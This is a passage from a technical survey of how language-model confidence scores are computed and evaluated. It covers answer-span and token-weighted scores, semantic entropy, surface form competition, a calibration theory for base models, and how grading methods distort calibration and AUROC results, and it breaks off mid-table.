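To explain the advantage of scoring the full response, Ma and colleagues plotted a running average of token probabilities for Llama 3.1 on GSM8K. Right and wrong responses start with similar averages, since many share the same opening phrases. Later the average tends to rise in responses that end in a right answer and fall in the others. Small differences between tokens add up, so no single token has to be informative.

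This explanation is plausible, but lower ECE is weak evidence for it. The average token probability is lower over ordinary prose than over a number that the reasoning has already determined. When accuracy is well below 1, a lower score is better calibrated even if it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Ma and colleagues do not report AUROC, but they do report Brier scores, which give some evidence of whether the score separates them. For Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, the arithmetic mean over the full response has a Brier score of 0.131, compared with 0.145 for a constant equal to the model's accuracy and 0.167 for the answer-only mean. The full response therefore contains a little information about correctness. On GSMHard, its Brier score of 0.416 is far worse than the constant's 0.228.

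Ma and colleagues also tried a score that takes more computation. They kept the reasoning fixed, ran the model several times with random parts of the network switched off (dropout), and measured how much the distribution over the answer tokens varied. This score had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models, for example 0.152 for Llama 3.1. But they chose the dropout rate for each model and dataset using 100 graded examples, and the rate had a large effect. For Llama 3.1, raising it from 0.10 to 0.20 reduced ECE on those examples from 0.308 to 0.141 on GSMHard, but increased it from 0.159 to 0.576 on GSM8K. Part of the advantage may therefore come from fitting the scale of the score to each dataset.

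#### Recalibration and transfer

Calibrating the answer-only scores on graded examples removed most of their calibration error. Isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises, reduced the ECE of the arithmetic mean to between 0.003 and 0.077. Temperature scaling left it between 0.022 and 0.131. Calibration took fewer graded examples on GSMHard than on the easier datasets. Ma and colleagues point out that a small random sample from an easy dataset contains few confident mistakes, so it gives little information about overconfidence.

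Recalibration also removed most of the full response's advantage. For Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, all four scores had an ECE of 0.054 to 0.056 after isotonic regression. The answer-only mean then had a Brier score of 0.134, almost as good as the full-response score before recalibration, so the small differences among values near 1 contained some information. For Qwen3 4B, the recalibrated answer-only mean had Brier scores of 0.059 on GSM8K and 0.217 on GSMHard, slightly worse than always predicting the model's accuracy (0.058 and 0.210). Its low ECE after recalibration is therefore weak evidence that it can identify mistakes.

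*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compares token probabilities with confidence stated in words, and likewise found that which signal is better can depend on the measurement method, even for the same answers.

The corrections often failed on other data. The table shows the ECE of the answer-only arithmetic mean after Ma and colleagues fitted a correction on one model and dataset and applied it to another. "Llama" is Llama 3.1 8B and "Qwen" is Qwen3 4B.

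| Fitted on | Applied to | Uncorrected | Isotonic | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.113 | 0.295 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.304 |
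| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.824 |

A correction fitted on hard problems greatly lowers scores near 1, which makes them too low for easy problems. A correction fitted on easy problems doesn't lower them enough for hard problems, but the small reduction still helps.

The result in the last row probably has a different cause. Qwen's answer scores are so close to 1 that a slightly lower score is unusual and may indicate a wrong answer. The same score is ordinary for Llama, so a curve fitted on Qwen lowers Llama's scores far too much.

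#### Direct answers

For a direct answer such as "James Watt", the full response and the answer span contain nearly the same tokens, so it matters little which one is scored. Scores near 1 also seem less likely when the model has not reasoned its way to the answer first. In the GPT-3 test by Si and colleagues, the normalized probabilities on HotpotQA averaged about 0.55, assuming they were too high throughout. This is only a rough comparison with the arithmetic results because the models and questions were different.

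The length of the visible answer can be misleading because the answer's probability also depends on any hidden reasoning. If a model reasons at length and shows the user only "12", the results of Ma and colleagues are still relevant.

### Weighting tokens instead of cutting

Cutting out a span treats every token as either essential or irrelevant. A softer method gives each token a weight. As Li and colleagues note, both methods fit one formula:

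S = Π P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)^wₜ, multiplying over all n tokens

| Score | Weight wₜ |
|---|---|
| Raw sequence probability | 1 for every token |
| Length-normalized probability | 1/n for every token |
| Answer-span score (product) | 1 inside the span, 0 outside |
| MARS | 1/(2n) + uₜ/2, where uₜ is the token's importance |
| Contextualized Sequence Likelihood | the token's share of the model's attention |

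#### Importance for meaning

Bakman and colleagues introduced Meaning-Aware Response Scoring in *MARS* in 2024. The importance values uₜ add up to one, so half the total weight is spread evenly and half depends on meaning. To measure a phrase's importance, they remove it from the answer and use a second model, trained to judge whether two answers are equivalent, to check whether the shortened answer still matches the original. If it does not, the phrase is important. A softmax with a temperature of 0.01 turns the second model's scores into importance values. A difference of 0.05 between two scores then makes one phrase about 150 times as important as the other, so nearly all the importance can fall on a single phrase. They divide each phrase's importance equally among its tokens. To save computation, they trained a 110-million-parameter model to find the phrases and their importance in one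 pass.

Suppose their example answer, "Mars is the Red Planet", has five tokens, with probability 0.60 for "Mars" and 0.95 for each of the others. The length-normalized probability is 0.87. If all the importance falls on "Mars", its weight is 0.6 and each other token's is 0.1, so the MARS score is 0.72. An answer-span score would be 0.60.

With equal division, MARS doesn't change the score of an answer that is a single phrase. Each of the n tokens has importance 1/n, so its weight is 1/(2n) + 1/(2n) = 1/n, the same as in the length-normalized probability. "Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar" on its own would still score 0.67. Bakman and colleagues also tried giving all of a phrase's importance to its least probable token, which would lower that score to 0.37. In their tests on TriviaQA, this did about as well as equal division.

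They compared MARS with length-normalized probability on five Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five models.

| Questions | Length-normalized | MARS |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.700 | 0.748 |
| Natural Questions | 0.673 | 0.696 |
| WebQA | 0.647 | 0.660 |

MARS was better in all 15 comparisons, by 0.028 on average and 0.058 at most. On 415 medical questions, AUROC rose only from 0.624 to 0.629. Bakman and colleagues suggest that medical answers need explanations of several sentences, which would make it harder to pick out a few decisive words. They did not compare MARS with the raw probability or a plain answer-span score, so the gain could come partly from undoing the dilution that length normalization causes.

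#### Attention weights

Lin, Trivedi and Sun took the weights from the model itself. Their 2024 method, Contextualized Sequence Likelihood (CSL), uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of weights. The score is

C = Σ wₜ × log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with wₜ = aₜ / Σ aₛ, summing over all answer tokens s

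where aₜ is the attention on answer token t. To obtain it, they show the model its own answer and ask whether the answer is correct. They ignore the verdict and record how much attention the last token of this prompt gives to each token of the answer. The weights can therefore change with the question. For a sentence about the Moon landing of July 20, 1969, a question about when it happened increased attention on the date.

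Most heads have other functions, so Lin, Trivedi and Sun chose the ten whose weights gave the best AUROC on 1,000 graded questions and averaged those heads' weights. They tested Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and CoQA, a set of conversations that are each about a supplied text. The comparison included TokenSAR, an earlier method that removes one token at a time and uses a second model to measure the change in meaning. The table gives average AUROC over the three models.

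| Score | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sequence probability | 0.886 | 0.693 | 0.698 |
| Length-normalized probability | 0.882 | 0.721 | 0.717 |
| TokenSAR | 0.882 | 0.730 | 0.720 |
| CSL | 0.901 | 0.761 | 0.728 |

CSL ranked answers best on all three datasets, with the largest gain on Natural Questions. But it used 1,000 graded questions from each test dataset to choose its attention heads, while the other scores used none. When Lin, Trivedi and Sun chose the heads on CoQA instead, average AUROC was 0.891 on TriviaQA and 0.736 on Natural Questions. The gain over length normalization was then about half the original gain on TriviaQA and less than 40% of it on Natural Questions.

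The table also weakens the case for using raw probability by default for short answers. Length normalization was better by 0.028 on Natural Questions and 0.019 on CoQA, and worse by only 0.004 on TriviaQA.

Neither method produces a probability of correctness. Lin, Trivedi and Sun report good calibration for CSL only after fitting a further correction to graded answers.

#### Later work on token selection

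More recent papers have used or criticized token weighting without always retesting it. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces models' knowledge from training data to outputs, uses MARS as a ready-made measure of uncertainty. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025), which describes a bank's customer-support system, argues that token weighting does not scale to long answers, where correctness no longer depends on a few tokens. The small gain on medical questions fits this view, but the paper did not test MARS or CSL.

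Li and colleagues tested whether the probabilities of selected tokens matter in UQAC, a method that follows attention back from the final answer to related tokens in the reasoning and multiplies those tokens' probabilities. They kept the selected tokens but replaced each probability with the average for the whole response. Across eight models and four sets of mathematics problems, average ECE fell from 0.308 to 0.236. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5 models, replacing every probability with one constant also generally improved calibration.

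With a constant, the score depends only on the number of selected tokens and falls as that number grows. A response with more steps related to the answer therefore gets lower confidence, which may work because harder problems need more steps. (These ECE values are probably not comparable with those of Ma and colleagues. For length-normalized probability, ECE stays between 0.32 and 0.44 while accuracy ranges from 9% to 89%, which suggests that Li and colleagues balanced the numbers of right and wrong responses.)

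## One answer in many wordings

Suppose a user asks in which city George Washington took the oath as the first president of the United States. A model has four possible replies, with these raw sequence probabilities:

| Reply | Probability | City |
|---|---|---|
| "Boston" | 0.34 | Boston |
| "New York City" | 0.30 | New York |
| "New York" | 0.26 | New York |
| "NYC" | 0.10 | New York |

"Boston" is the most likely string, but New York is the most likely answer because its three wordings together make up 66% of samples (0.30 + 0.26 + 0.10). The raw score of "New York City" is less than half of that.

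The meaning-level probability of an answer is the total probability of all the strings that express it. If c is the set of those strings, then

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summing over every string s in c

Cutting or reweighting tokens cannot recover this sum, because the missing probability is on other strings. All four replies contain only the answer, so an answer-span score is the same as the raw score.

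A system that finds the most probable string will answer "Boston". Greedy decoding does better here because two of the replies begin with "New", which gives that token a probability of 0.56, and it then continues to "New York City". If every wording had started with a different token, greedy decoding would have picked "Boston" too.

### Surface form competition

In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described this problem for multiple-choice questions in which the model scores the text of each option. One question asks what a human should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only "Whirlpool bath" makes sense, but a model is far more likely to write "bathtub", which is not an option. The probabilities of all strings sum to one, so the probability assigned to "bathtub" is unavailable to "Whirlpool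 bath", and a worse option can score higher.

Their second example is a question about the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada", but it ranks "Canada" first when "U.S. of A." replaces "USA".

Holtzman and colleagues did not try to find all the wordings of each option and add them up. They divided each option's probability by its prior likelihood, which is how probable the same words are without the question:

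score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | x_domain)

Here x_domain is a short text that signals what kind of answer should follow. For the commonsense questions it is "? the answer is:". The logarithm of this score is the domain conditional pointwise mutual information, or PMI_DC. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.0004 after the question and 0.000001 after the short text, while "puddle" has 0.002 and 0.0001. The scores are 400 and 20, so "whirlpool bath" scores higher despite its lower raw probability.

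The table shows accuracy in percent for the largest GPT-3 model on five of their 13 datasets.

| Dataset | Raw probability | Length-normalized | Divided by prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

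The correction helped on most datasets, but it lowered accuracy by about ten points on ARC-Easy.

The corrected score cannot replace the meaning-level probability, whether or not it improves accuracy. A score of 400 is not a probability, and it measures how much the question raised an option's likelihood, not how often the model would give that answer. The correction also creates a new bias. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that an answer that fits many different questions has a high prior, so dividing by the prior penalizes it.

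### When competition can change the choice

Wiegreffe and colleagues also worked out when surface form competition can affect a multiple-choice answer at all. They add up the raw probabilities of the options and call the total the probability mass on answer choices, or PMA. The rest, 1 − PMA, is on strings outside the list. If y₁ is the most probable option and y₂ the second, competition cannot change the choice when

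1 − PMA < P(y₁ | x) − P(y₂ | x)

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other strings. Even if all of that belonged to other wordings of "puddle", the total for that answer would be only 0.45.

In tests of six models on OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, nearly all the probability fell on the answer options when the prompt listed them with letters and included one solved example. For instruction-tuned models given the options and two solved examples, competition between wordings of the same answer could have changed the choice on at most 5% of the questions.

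More probability on the options did not always mean higher accuracy. On MMLU, the rank correlation between the two across prompts was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 but −0.84 for both OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3 model, curie. Dividing by the prior always improved accuracy when the prompt left out the options, and generally reduced it for the strongest models. Competition is therefore real, but it explains fewer of the errors on multiple-choice questions than Holtzman and colleagues suggested.

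#### The same condition does not protect confidence

The condition guarantees that the model's preferred option stays the same, but not that the option's raw probability is close to its meaning-level probability. In the example, the other 0.10 could belong to "bathtub" and similar strings, so the meaning-level probability of the chosen option could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65.

That range is narrow only because little probability is outside the list. Suppose the two options have probabilities of 0.52 and 0.04. The other strings have 0.44, which is less than the 0.48 gap between the options, so the choice is safe. But the meaning-level probability of the chosen option could be as high as 0.96. If it is 0.96 and the model is right 96% of the time on such questions, the raw score is too low by 44 percentage points. Whenever the outside probability is less than the gap, it is also below 0.5,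 so the error can approach 50 percentage points but not reach it.

Candidate normalization does not solve this. Dividing by the list's total probability gives 0.52/0.56 = 0.93, which is about right if most of the remaining 0.44 is on other wordings of the chosen answer. If it is on a third answer that the list omits, the model gives the chosen answer only 52% of the time.

A similar guarantee applies to free-form questions, even though they have no list of options. If one string has a raw probability above 0.5, it must express the model's most likely answer, because all other strings together have less. Below 0.5 there is no such guarantee, as the "Boston" example shows. In both cases the raw probability is only a lower limit on the meaning-level probability. Listing the options in the prompt, which worked well for Wiegreffe and colleagues, is impossible here. Example answers in a prompt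 can encourage a uniform style, but they can't specify whether to write "New York" or "New York City".

### Estimating the sum

A complete list of the strings that mean "New York" would be endless. The paraphrasing method of Jiang and colleagues added up a few variants made by translation. Most later work samples from the model instead. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used three steps:

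1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Add up the string probabilities in each group and compute the entropy over groups.

For the second step, Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, meaning each follows logically from the other. The comparison has to include the question, because "Paris" alone makes no statement. After "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other. A smaller model trained to recognize entailment checks both directions. Kuhn and colleagues labeled 300 generated answers by hand and found that this method was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

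Mutual entailment is a strict test. If the question is where Washington took his oath, "Manhattan" entails "New York City" but not the reverse, so the two answers would end up in different groups even though both are right.

The entropy over groups is the semantic entropy:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x), summing over all meanings c

For the four replies about Washington, the ordinary entropy over strings is 1.31 and the semantic entropy is 0.64. If the replies had named four different cities, both would be 1.31.

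Semantic entropy has one value per question, whichever answer the system shows. It is 0.64 whether the user sees "Boston" or "NYC", but the meaning-level probability is 0.34 for "Boston" and 0.66 for "NYC". A confidence score for one answer should therefore be the probability of its group.

#### Adding probabilities or counting samples

One way to estimate the probability of a group is to add up the raw probabilities of the different strings in the sample. This misses any wording that did not come up. With ten samples, there is a 35% chance that "NYC" never appears, and the sum for New York is then 0.56 instead of 0.66.

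The other way is to calculate the share of samples in the group. This requires no token probabilities and handles rare wordings, but it is noisy. The standard error of New York's share is 0.15 with 10 samples and 0.07 with 50.

Kuhn and colleagues added up the probabilities within each group, then averaged the logarithms of these sums, giving every group equal weight. They call the result an unbiased estimate of the entropy, but for the Washington question the formula as written gives 0.75 instead of 0.64, even when the sample contains every wording. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, computed the entropy from counts instead.

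Reporting the share of the largest group also tends to overestimate that answer's probability, because chance partly determines which group is largest. If two answers each have a true probability of 0.50, the larger share in 50 samples is 0.56 on average. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* includes a version of the score that avoids this by using 25 of the samples to pick the answer and the other 25 to measure its share, then averaging over ten random splits.

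Both estimates also depend on sampling at a temperature of 1. If "Boston" and "NYC" are single tokens, a temperature of 0.5 raises New York's share from 0.66 to 0.74. A temperature that distorts the probability estimate can still be the best one for finding errors. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy had its best AUROC at 0.5, because that temperature balanced the accuracy and variety of the samples.

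#### How well semantic entropy ranks answers

With the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, an open model similar to GPT-3, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. It did better than entropy over strings, with or without length normalization. Counting the distinct meanings among ten samples gave AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the model averaged 1.9 distinct meanings for questions it answered correctly and 3.9 for questions it answered incorrectly.

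However, in later tests by Aichberger and colleagues, the likelihood of a single greedy answer ranked short answers slightly better. Adding up the likelihoods of different wordings makes the number easier to interpret, but it may not improve the ranking.

Kuhn and colleagues did not measure calibration, arguing that a Brier score would require the total probability of every wording of the correct answer, which is intractable for free-form text. Their objection applies to computing that total by adding up string probabilities. The share of sampled answers with the same meaning estimates it without listing every wording, and later calibration studies have relied on this share.

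### Several acceptable answers

Grouping by meaning doesn't help when a question has several right answers. A model asked for a prime number below ten might answer 2, 3, 5 or 7 with probability 0.25 each. Every answer is right, but none has a probability above 0.25 even after grouping, and the semantic entropy is the maximum possible for four answers.

Flores and colleagues designed two scores for such cases. Both use the 100 most probable strings that beam search finds, ordered from p₁ downward:

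ratio = p₁ / p_k  and  tail thinness = Σ pᵢ²

The ratio compares the best string with an average one, and Flores and colleagues choose its rank k using separate data. They compute tail thinness after rescaling the probabilities to add up to one, and it is high when a few strings have most of the probability. If the four primes have 0.25 each and the next string has almost nothing, the ratio is very large for any k above 4, even though p₁ is low.

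They fine-tuned small versions of BART and Flan-T5 and measured how well each score's ranking agreed with answer quality. The table gives the rank correlations for question answering, where quality is word overlap with the reference.

| Score | HotpotQA, BART | HotpotQA, Flan-T5 | SQuAD, BART | SQuAD, Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.209 | 0.302 | 0.391 | 0.577 |
| Ratio | 0.249 | 0.360 | 0.505 | 0.565 |
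| Tail thinness | 0.255 | 0.451 | 0.493 | 0.582 |

Tail thinness did better than average token probability in all four columns, though only barely in the last. Neither score estimates the chance that an answer is right, and the rank correlation used to compare them measures discrimination, although Flores and colleagues describe the result as better calibration.

The scores also don't depend on what the strings mean. Four likely strings could be four wordings of one answer, four different right answers, or four conflicting answers of which at most one is right. The four replies about Washington would get the same ratio and tail thinness if they named four different cities. Under these scores, probability spread over a few strings counts as a sign of confidence, which is reasonable for wordings of one answer or different right answers but wrong for conflicting ones.

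Ilia and Aziz separate the cases by judging each sampled answer. Their example is "What is a date?", which could be about a fruit, a day or a romantic meeting. A second model decides whether each of the N samples is an acceptable answer to any plausible reading of the question, and the score, PROBAR, is the share that passes:

PROBAR(x) = (number of samples judged acceptable) / N

For the question about primes, PROBAR is 1 if the judge makes no mistakes. PROBAR ranked answers better than semantic entropy on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions in tests with OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters.

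The judge, Mistral Nemo, is not given the reference answers, but for one of the datasets it relies on its own knowledge of the subject. It dates from 2024 and the OPT models from 2022, so part of the gain may come from the judge's better knowledge. If so, PROBAR measures something closer to an outside assessment than to the OPT model's own confidence.

### Calibration of the summed probabilities

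*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, posted in November 2025 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026) examines whether meaning-level probabilities are calibrated. The researchers offer a theory of when these summed probabilities should match accuracy, and test it on far more models than any other study discussed so far.

#### A function from strings to meanings

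The theory starts with a function B that assigns every possible reply to a class. For the Washington question, B puts "New York City", "New York" and "NYC" in one class and "Boston" in another. The model's probability for class k is

π_x(k) = Σ P(z | x), summing over every string z with B_x(z) = k

This is the meaning-level probability in a different notation. The class with the highest probability, k*, is the model's answer, and π_x(k*) is its confidence. The answer is correct if the reference answer y belongs to the same class. The model is calibrated with respect to B if

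P(B_x(y) = k* | π_x(k*) = p) = p, for every p that occurs

So among all questions where the top answer has a total probability of 0.66, that answer should be right 66% of the time. B can be any function, and a model may be calibrated for one choice of B but not another.

#### Calibration and local loss optimality

Training a base model minimizes the average negative log-likelihood of real text, known as the cross-entropy loss. Nakkiran and colleagues show that when a model is poorly calibrated, a simple change to it would lower this loss. For example, if a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.70 on some group of questions but is right only 60% of the time, making all wordings of that answer somewhat less likely would lower the loss.

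In symbols, the adjusted model is

P̃(z | x) ∝ P(z | x) × exp(τ(π_x(k*)) × 1[B_x(z) = k*])

The bracket is 1 for strings in the top class and 0 for all others. The function τ turns the model's confidence into an adjustment between −1 and 1, so all wordings of the top answer change by the same factor. A model is locally loss-optimal for these adjustments if none of them lowers its average loss:

E[−log P(y | x)] ≤ E[−log P̃(y | x)], for every function τ

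Their central theorem states that a model is perfectly calibrated with respect to B exactly when it is locally loss-optimal in this sense.

A single group of questions is enough to see why. Let π be the confidence, a the accuracy and t the adjustment. The average loss changes by

Δ(t) = log(1 − π + π eᵗ) − a t

At t = 0, the slope of this curve is π − a, the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the gap is positive, a small decrease in t lowers the loss, and if it is negative, a small increase does. The curve bends upward everywhere, so no adjustment helps if the gap is zero. With π = 0.70 and a = 0.60, the best value is t = −0.44. This lowers the top answer's probability to 0.60 and reduces the average loss by 0.023.

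The theorem holds for every model, every function B and every set of questions, but it does not establish whether any real model is locally loss-optimal.

#### The conjecture about base models

Nakkiran and colleagues apply the theorem to real models by assuming that training has already made every improvement that is easy to learn. A base model should then be calibrated if the adjustments above are easy to learn.

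Adjusting the probability of an answer is difficult because a model writes one token at a time. To make New York less likely as an answer, it has to lower the probabilities of "New" and "NYC" at the first step, but not that of "Boston". This requires predicting which answer each beginning will lead to. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the adjustment takes only a small extra calculation if the model can predict at every point how likely it is to end up in the top class.

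They simplify this into a testable condition. A base model should be calibrated with respect to B if it can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers to the question, π_x, before writing anything. For example, it has to be able to predict that it would say "New York" about two times in three, even if it doesn't know the right answer.

The steps of the argument have different kinds of support:

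| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Calibration is equivalent to local loss optimality | Proved |
| A model that can track its own answer probabilities needs only a small addition to make the adjustments | Proved |
| Such adjustments are then easy to learn in training | Conjectured |
| Base models have already made all easily learned improvements | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker claim |
| Base models are calibrated when they can predict their own answers | Conjectured, and supported by experiments |

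The argument also assumes that the test questions resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

The theory predicts calibration for base models that answer directly. It does not predict calibration for models post-trained to maximize rewards or human preferences instead of likelihood. It also does not predict calibration for chain-of-thought answers, where the model reasons in writing first, because on a hard problem the model usually cannot predict its answer before reasoning.

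#### Over 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA (short facts chosen to be difficult), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics). They prompted the models to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, reasoning followed by an answer. Including both base and post-trained versions, they ran more than 650 evaluations.

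For every question, the researchers put five solved examples in the prompt and sampled 50 responses at a temperature of 1. For short mathematical answers, a program extracted the result and put it in a standard form. For full-sentence answers, a post-trained Qwen3 model extracted the core answer, and it also grouped equivalent answers to the factual questions. The confidence was the share of responses in the largest group, and the answer counted as correct if that group matched the reference. The researchers measured calibration with a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE) that avoids hard boundaries between bins.

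Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Short phrases and full sentences gave similar results, even though the example sentences varied in structure to encourage different wordings. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated too, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions, by contrast, had found that larger base models were better calibrated.

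The models can be well calibrated here without answering well. A base model that has to solve a hard problem immediately may spread its probability over many numbers. If its top answer has a share of 0.10 and is right 10% of the time, the model is perfectly calibrated.

Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. The clearest comparison uses three versions of Mistral 7B. The version trained further on human preferences, with direct preference optimization, was significantly worse calibrated than the base model and the version fine-tuned only to imitate example responses. Like pretraining, that fine-tuning minimizes cross-entropy, so the result fits the theory well, but it comes from only one family of models.

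*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also reports worse calibration in post-trained models than in base models. It measured confidence by explicitly prompting the models for it, so its results support the general pattern but do not test summed probabilities.

Chain-of-thought answers to mathematics problems were poorly calibrated for both base and post-trained models. Base models were underconfident. For example, if 60% of a model's solutions to a problem give the answer 12 and the rest give many different answers, its confidence in 12 is 0.60, but on GSM8K the most common answer was almost always right. Post-trained models were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

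By contrast, the answer-span scores of Ma and colleagues were far too high after reasoning. Unlike those scores, the share of samples reflects how often different chains of reasoning disagree.

#### Testing the condition directly

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested whether models that can predict their own answers are better calibrated. They added a small number of trainable parameters to each of five Qwen2.5 base models, which ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained these additions to answer GSM8K questions immediately, without the reasoning or the surrounding sentence. The training targets were the model's own sampled answers, right or wrong.

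Across the fifteen combinations of model and response style, calibration error was low where the additions closely matched the model's own distribution, as predicted. The combinations with a poor match and high calibration error were the chain-of-thought answers and the full-sentence answers of the smallest model. This is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than the overall results because it includes a direct measure of the match. But it covers only one dataset and one model family, and the chain-of-thought answers account for much of the pattern. Reasoning could make answers harder to predict and also harm calibration for some other reason.

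#### Sums and single strings

These results are about the total probability of an answer across all its wordings, estimated from 50 samples, and do not show that the raw probability of one string is calibrated. If a model were perfectly calibrated at the level of meaning, New York would be right 66% of the time on questions like the one about Washington. The string "New York City" would still have a raw probability of 0.30, which is 36 percentage points too low.

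The raw probability could be calibrated for a different event. If B puts every string in a class of its own, calibration depends on how often the reference answer matches the model's likeliest string word for word. "Boston" would then need to be the exact reference text on 34% of such questions. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test this version of B, and it is of little use to someone who wants to know whether the answer is right.

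## How grading, metrics and rescaling change the verdict

Calibration error and AUROC both compare confidence scores with judgments of whether each answer is correct. Those judgments are trivial for multiple-choice questions, which have one correct letter. For free-form answers, researchers have to choose a grading method, and their choice can change which confidence score performs best.

### Four ways to mark an answer

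- **Exact match.** The answer has to be identical to a reference answer, usually after a program has removed capitals, punctuation and articles.
- **Word overlap.** ROUGE-L, a common version, finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. Precision is the length of that series divided by the length of the answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Answers above a chosen threshold count as right.
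- **Entailment.** A trained model checks whether the answer, read together with the question, implies the reference.
- **Model judge.** A large language model reads the question, the reference and the answer, and decides whether the answer is right.

Suppose the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species* and the reference is "Charles Darwin".

| Answer | Exact match | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-L F1 | Careful reader |
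|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Charles Darwin" | right | 1.00 | 1.00 | right |
| "Darwin" | wrong | 0.50 | 0.67 | right |
| "It was written by Charles Darwin in 1859" | wrong | 1.00 | 0.40 | right |
| "Charles Lyell" | wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 | wrong |
| "Charles Darwin or Alfred Russel Wallace" | wrong | 1.00 | 0.50 | wrong |

No F1 threshold can accept the full sentence and reject Lyell, a different scientist. Recall does not penalize the extra words, but it also gives full marks to the answer that names two people. An entailment test should accept the full sentence if it only checks whether the answer implies the reference. If the reference must also imply the answer, the test could reject the full sentence, because the reference does not mention 1859. A model judge would probably give the same grades as the careful reader, but it can make mistakes too.

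### Correct paraphrases marked wrong

Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated, but the grader rejects a share f of the right answers because of their wording and accepts a share e of the wrong ones. Among answers with confidence p, the measured accuracy is

p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × e

If a grader rejects 20% of correct answers (f = 0.20) and accepts no wrong ones (e = 0), a calibrated score looks overconfident. Answers with 70% confidence are graded correct only 56% of the time. The gap grows with confidence, from 6 percentage points at 30% to 18 points at 90%. The same grader would make an underconfident score look calibrated if answers with 56% confidence were really right 70% of the time. Accepting wrong answers instead makes a calibrated score look underconfident.

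### When the grader and the score both depend on length

Grading errors also affect AUROC. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes errors unrelated to the confidence score from errors correlated with it.

For unrelated errors, let A be the true AUROC, u the share of accepted answers that are really right, and v the share of rejected answers that are really wrong. Their result simplifies to

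measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5) × (u + v − 1)

With u = 0.9 and v = 0.8, true values of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.71 and 0.64. The paper's main text calls such estimates unbiased, but its proof shows that they move toward 0.5. The methods keep the same ranking, apart from chance variation, as long as u + v is greater than 1.

Grading errors that correlate with a confidence score can change how scores rank against each other. Suppose a model gives 100 short and 100 long answers, half of each are right, and a score depends only on length, with short answers scoring higher. Its true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader rejects 60% of the right long answers and makes no other mistakes, the measured AUROC is 0.66. The score appears to detect errors only because both the score and the grader's mistakes depend on length.

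Santilli and colleagues tested this with four models of about 7 billion parameters and questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. They compared eight uncertainty methods under seven graders. Four graders measured word overlap and two, BERTScore and SentenceBERT, compared numerical representations of the texts. The others were AlignScore, a small model trained to check factual consistency, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as judge. (The exact count depends on whether the F1 and recall versions of ROUGE-L are separate graders.)

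Four people also marked 450 answers from one of the models. The table shows how well selected graders agreed with the four people, using Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement). The last column shows the rank correlation between a grader's marks and answer length.

| Grader | Agreement with people | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
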